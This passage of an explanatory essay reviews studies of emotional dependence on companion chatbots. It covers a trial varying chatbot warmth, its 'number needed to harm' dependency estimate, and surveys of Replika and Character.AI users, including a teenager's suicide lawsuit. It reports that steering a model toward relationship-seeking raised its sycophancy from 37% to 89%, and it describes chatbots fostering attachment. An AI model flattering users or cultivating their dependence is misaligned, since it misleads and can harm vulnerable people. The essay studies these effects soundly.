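Warm chatbots were therefore more appealing at first, but much of the advantage wore off. Sadness at the end of each week, which the researchers call separation distress, grew instead. People who had talked to warm chatbots also relied on them slightly more, felt slightly more comfortable telling them personal things, and were 5.8 points more inclined at the end of the month to seek AI companionship in future.

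The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and invited them to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent did so. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. Warm chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

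### More warmth was not always better

The 0.5 setting scored highest on engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future. At full strength, people liked the chatbot less and felt less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extreme displays of emotion, or claims to have lived a life, put people off when they exceed what people expect of something that isn't human. In Burgoon's terms this would be a negative violation, so at high settings premise 2 would fail before premise 4 applied.

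Commercial chatbots are fairly close to the most effective dose. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of 0.28.

Memory made surprisingly little difference, although participants noticed it. They rated how well the chatbot remembered earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 when it had a memory and 33 when it didn't. They saw a chatbot with a memory as slightly more of a friend, but did not find it more engaging or likeable. Warmth may have partly substituted for memory, because people whose chatbot had no memory still thought it remembered them better if it was warm.

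The topic mattered more. People who discussed personal matters ended up relying on the chatbot 8.6 points more than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month. (One of the questions about reliance asked whether they had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice, and advice about one's own life is easier to act on than a debate about tax.)

None of this measurably improved people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties into two scores. Users of warm and cold chatbots differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health and 0.04 on social health, with margins of error narrow enough to rule out all but small effects. Warm chatbots briefly lifted people's mood after each conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit also shrank. People who spent the month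 on personal topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who argued about policy. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the researchers suspect that the personal-topic group missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm.

Warmth also moved people's view of the chatbot 14.5 points away from "tool" and towards "friend", and raised their belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points. A user who comes to believe that a chatbot has feelings has more reason to take its affection as a sign that it cares about her.

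The steering vector also made the model more likely to agree with people. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% as the setting increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Some of the attachment that the researchers attribute to relationship-seeking may therefore be a response to the model's agreement with users.

### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting separated in individuals by estimating two trends for each participant. They measured liking by the trend in daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by the trend in weekly sadness.

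| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers call the combination of falling liking and rising wanting a dependency profile. It was more common among people with warm chatbots, and they express the difference as a "number needed to harm", a figure that epidemiologists use for the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

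number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with a warm chatbot − risk with a cold one).

The result was 23, meaning the two risks differed by about 4.3 percentage points. Given the other figures in the paper, the risks were roughly 25% for people with warm chatbots and 21% for people with cold ones. For people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, the result was 11.

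The profile depends only on the direction of the two trends, so the results do not show that one in 23 users of warm chatbots becomes addicted. Someone whose liking falls from 70 to 69 while their sadness rises from 10 to 11 fits the profile, even though they are hardly sad. The comparison is also with a cold chatbot, not with having no chatbot.

Another problem is that the figure of 23 partly repeats the finding that the novelty wore off. Sadness rose for more than two-thirds of participants, so whether a person fitted the profile depended largely on whether their liking fell. Over the month, liking fell for warm chatbots and rose for cold ones. More people with warm chatbots would therefore have fitted the profile even if warmth had no effect on how their sadness changed.

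Kirk and colleagues describe the profile as a signal of dependency formation. They point out that severe dependency involves pursuing something despite harm, which they did not observe.

### Fading surprise or boredom

The shrinking appeal of warm chatbots seems to fit Burgoon's theory. In the equation that separates surprise from warmth, an unexpectedly warm chatbot starts with a bonus and an unexpectedly cold one with a penalty, and both disappear as users learn what to expect. The gap between the two chatbots should therefore shrink from (b + c) times the difference in warmth to b times that difference. If fading surprise explained the whole decline, about 7 of the initial 11 points would have come from surprise and the remaining 4 from warmth itself.

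In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings of warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of cold ones rose by 0.19. This favours changing expectations over boredom as the explanation, because boredom should have lowered both ratings. People whose expectations were changing would come to take the warmth for granted and stop being disappointed by the coldness.

But other explanations fit too. People may have grown tired of the warm chatbot's mannerisms while learning to appreciate a cold one that got to the point. Personal conversations also began with an advantage over political ones and then lost it, which surprise at the chatbot's warmth doesn't obviously explain. Perhaps people had used up the topics they most wanted to discuss.

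The trial can't settle the matter because the researchers neither varied nor measured what people predicted. They did ask beforehand how sociable, warm and human people would like an AI assistant to be, but not how they expected it to be. The timing of the decline would have helped to distinguish fading surprise from boredom. In the earlier invented example, more than four-fifths of the surprise is gone after five sessions, whereas boredom would probably build up more slowly. Kirk and colleagues fitted straight lines to the 20 sessions, and these can't show whether the decline was steeper early on.

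The growth in attachment is harder to attribute to surprise. If users want the chatbot more because it keeps exceeding their expectations, that wanting should grow most in the first week. But separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when users should have come to expect a steady level of warmth, so surprise was probably not driving the increase by then.

The late rise may not show deepening dependence either. People reported whether they felt sad that their conversations were "finished this week", and in the fourth week they were finished for good. People may have felt sad about the ending even if they had stopped enjoying the conversations earlier. Comparing the warm and cold settings is more informative, because everybody faced the same ending, but the difference was small. Separation distress rose about 0.9 points a week faster for the warm settings than for the cold ones, and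 the result only just reached statistical significance.

The single-session evidence also counts against a strong version of premise 4. Surprise should be greatest in a first conversation, but one pleasant surprise doesn't seem to create a lasting desire for AI companionship. A month after a single conversation, people who had talked to a warm chatbot were no more interested in AI companionship than people who had talked to a cold one (a difference of 1.3 points, well within chance).

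Surprise could still matter by bringing people back for a second conversation. Outside an experiment, users who aren't charmed on the first evening may delete the app. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so nearly everyone came back whether they had been charmed or not. That was necessary for a fair comparison of the chatbots, but it removed the decision to return, which is where surprise is most likely to contribute to dependence. A better test of premise 4 would vary how much warmth new users expect, leave them free to stop, and measure dependence several months later.

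### Other trials

Companion chatbots look less habit-forming in a smaller trial. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 183 people were randomly assigned to chat with a companion or play word games for ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. Daily use is weak evidence of emotional dependence, though, since people can do a puzzle every morning without needing it to cope with their feelings.

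Chatbots have also done poorly at relieving loneliness beyond the short term. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned university students to interact with a supportive chatbot, interact with another student, or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas and colleagues, however, found that loneliness fell after each 15-minute session with a chatbot. Both results can be true, since immediate relief may not last. Kirk's participants similarly felt better after each conversation but were no healthier after a month.

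In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial that directly measured emotional dependence in 981 people. They assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot heavily.

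Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence, compared with open-ended ones. Kirk found that personal conversations increased reliance, but compared them with debates about UK policy. Those debates leave little room for seeking comfort, while open-ended conversations can include as much of it as the user likes. Kirk's questions about reliance also covered taking advice, which people can do without being dependent.

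Across all the groups in the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so heavy use might have made people lonely, or lonely people might have chosen to use it more.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

The same question arises with a study that Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service where people design and talk to personas, and 244 of them donated their chats. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) explains that the link between intense use and well-being depended on who the users were and what they wanted, although intense use at first appeared to go with higher well-being. People who took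 pride in their use or found it meaningful did well. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower well-being, especially when they mainly wanted companionship.

People who were more willing to tell the chatbot sensitive things had lower well-being. Zhang and Zhao find this striking because self-disclosure in human relationships is usually associated with higher well-being. Disclosing things to chatbots does make people feel closer to them, so the result shows that closeness can accompany lower well-being. But people in distress have more distressing things to disclose, so the disclosure may not have caused their unhappiness.

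The survey also suggests that people's stated motives don't reliably predict how they use chatbots. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason, but slightly more than half described their chatbot with a word such as "friend" or "companion", and more than 80% of the donated chat sessions centered on emotional and social support. Some people may have come to use the chatbots for companionship without expecting to, and others may have been embarrassed to give that reason. The 80% figure also depends on the AI tools that the researchers used to sort the chats.

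Following people over time helps a little in establishing the direction of causation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people accounted for the link. This fits the part of the definition of dependence about neglecting other things. However, nearly two-thirds of the users did not return for the second survey, and the researchers could only correct for this statistically. Of those who did return, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using chatbots altogether.

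Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four, and between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots socially at any given time. Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got conflicting results.

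| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use four months later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (a broader measure) | Yes | No |

Both measures support the idea that lonely people turn to chatbots, but only the single question supports the idea that chatbots then make them lonelier. Dunn's explanation is that a person's general sense of social connection changes slowly, while feelings of isolation come and go. That is reasonable, but a single question is also a fairly crude measure, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. If loneliness and chatbot use do increase each other, that loop could sustain dependence even without surprise. The loop can't be very strong in most people, because average social use of chatbots did not change significantly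 over the year.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that chatbots can increase loneliness, but for reasons that have little to do with affection. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. People who took the longer break saw more people in person and became slightly less lonely, and the difference in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they resumed using AI. But 84% of participants mainly used AI for productivity, and without it they asked other people for help. Even a chatbot with no warmth can evidently replace some conversations with colleagues by helping with practical tasks.

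*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Reddit users who joined Replika discussions with similar users who hadn't, using posts from up to a year before and a year after they first joined. After joining, Replika users wrote more about emotions and other people, but also used more language associated with grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The joining date may not show when people started using Replika, because they may join a forum long after they download the app, and perhaps because something has gone wrong. The researchers identified users from posts written since January 2023, so the data probably include many people who were mourning their companions after the update that February. Some of the grief may be a reaction to their companions becoming less warm, rather than an effect of ordinary use.

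### A small number of intense relationships

Averages may hide the users who become dependent. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI, after excluding those that were only role-play. They distinguish reliance on a chatbot for emotional support, which can be harmless, from overreliance, which is compulsive or exclusive or reduces the user's autonomy. They treat harm as a separate outcome that may or may not follow.

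The researchers looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and found at least one of them in 63.2% of the histories, and signs of harm in 10.5%. The most common behaviours were mild. The most widespread was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion; one user, for example, asked a chatbot about its life as a spy. Clearer signs of overreliance were much rarer. In sixteen histories, a user sought comfort from the chatbot in a way the researchers classed as emotional dependence. In five, the user said they had no need to talk to others, and in one, the user returned compulsively. Five histories contained 61% of all the messages with any of the 14 behaviours.

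Harm and overreliance often occurred together, partly because the researchers counted "dependency" as a harm. The transcripts also can't show whether a user's life outside the app was getting better or worse.

The most serious allegations concern individuals. Nguyen and colleagues cite the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide. His mother alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, which he experienced as a romantic partner, and withdrew from his offline activities. The lawsuit can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot, and a trial of healthy adults who chat for ten minutes a day provides little evidence of how often something like this happens.

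Some people may be ready to bond with any new chatbot. Hwang and colleagues first surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, then had 110 of them talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot, instructed only to be a companion that listens, responds and keeps its answers short. At first, participants saw it quite differently from their own companions. From the third week, their views of the two began to converge, and their opinions of their own companion predicted their opinions of the new one.

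If companionship develops this way, it depends more on repeated contact and a willing user than on a striking first impression. But only 84 people remained in the fourth week, and their views might have converged partly because people who disliked the plain chatbot had left. The study also had no group of people without a companion, who might have warmed to the chatbot more slowly or not at all.

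In the survey, users who engaged most with their companions also reported the most attachment and dependence. Hwang and colleagues interpret engagement as a step toward dependence, but they measured both at the same time, and dependence also leads users to engage more.

One user whose conversations Nguyen and colleagues read had a romantic relationship with a chatbot called Alaric and credited it with keeping her alive. She felt guilty about not making enough time for it. She also complained that it had stopped sending her gifts, flowers and poems. Whether or not the first poem had surprised her, she had come to expect such gestures and was hurt by their absence.
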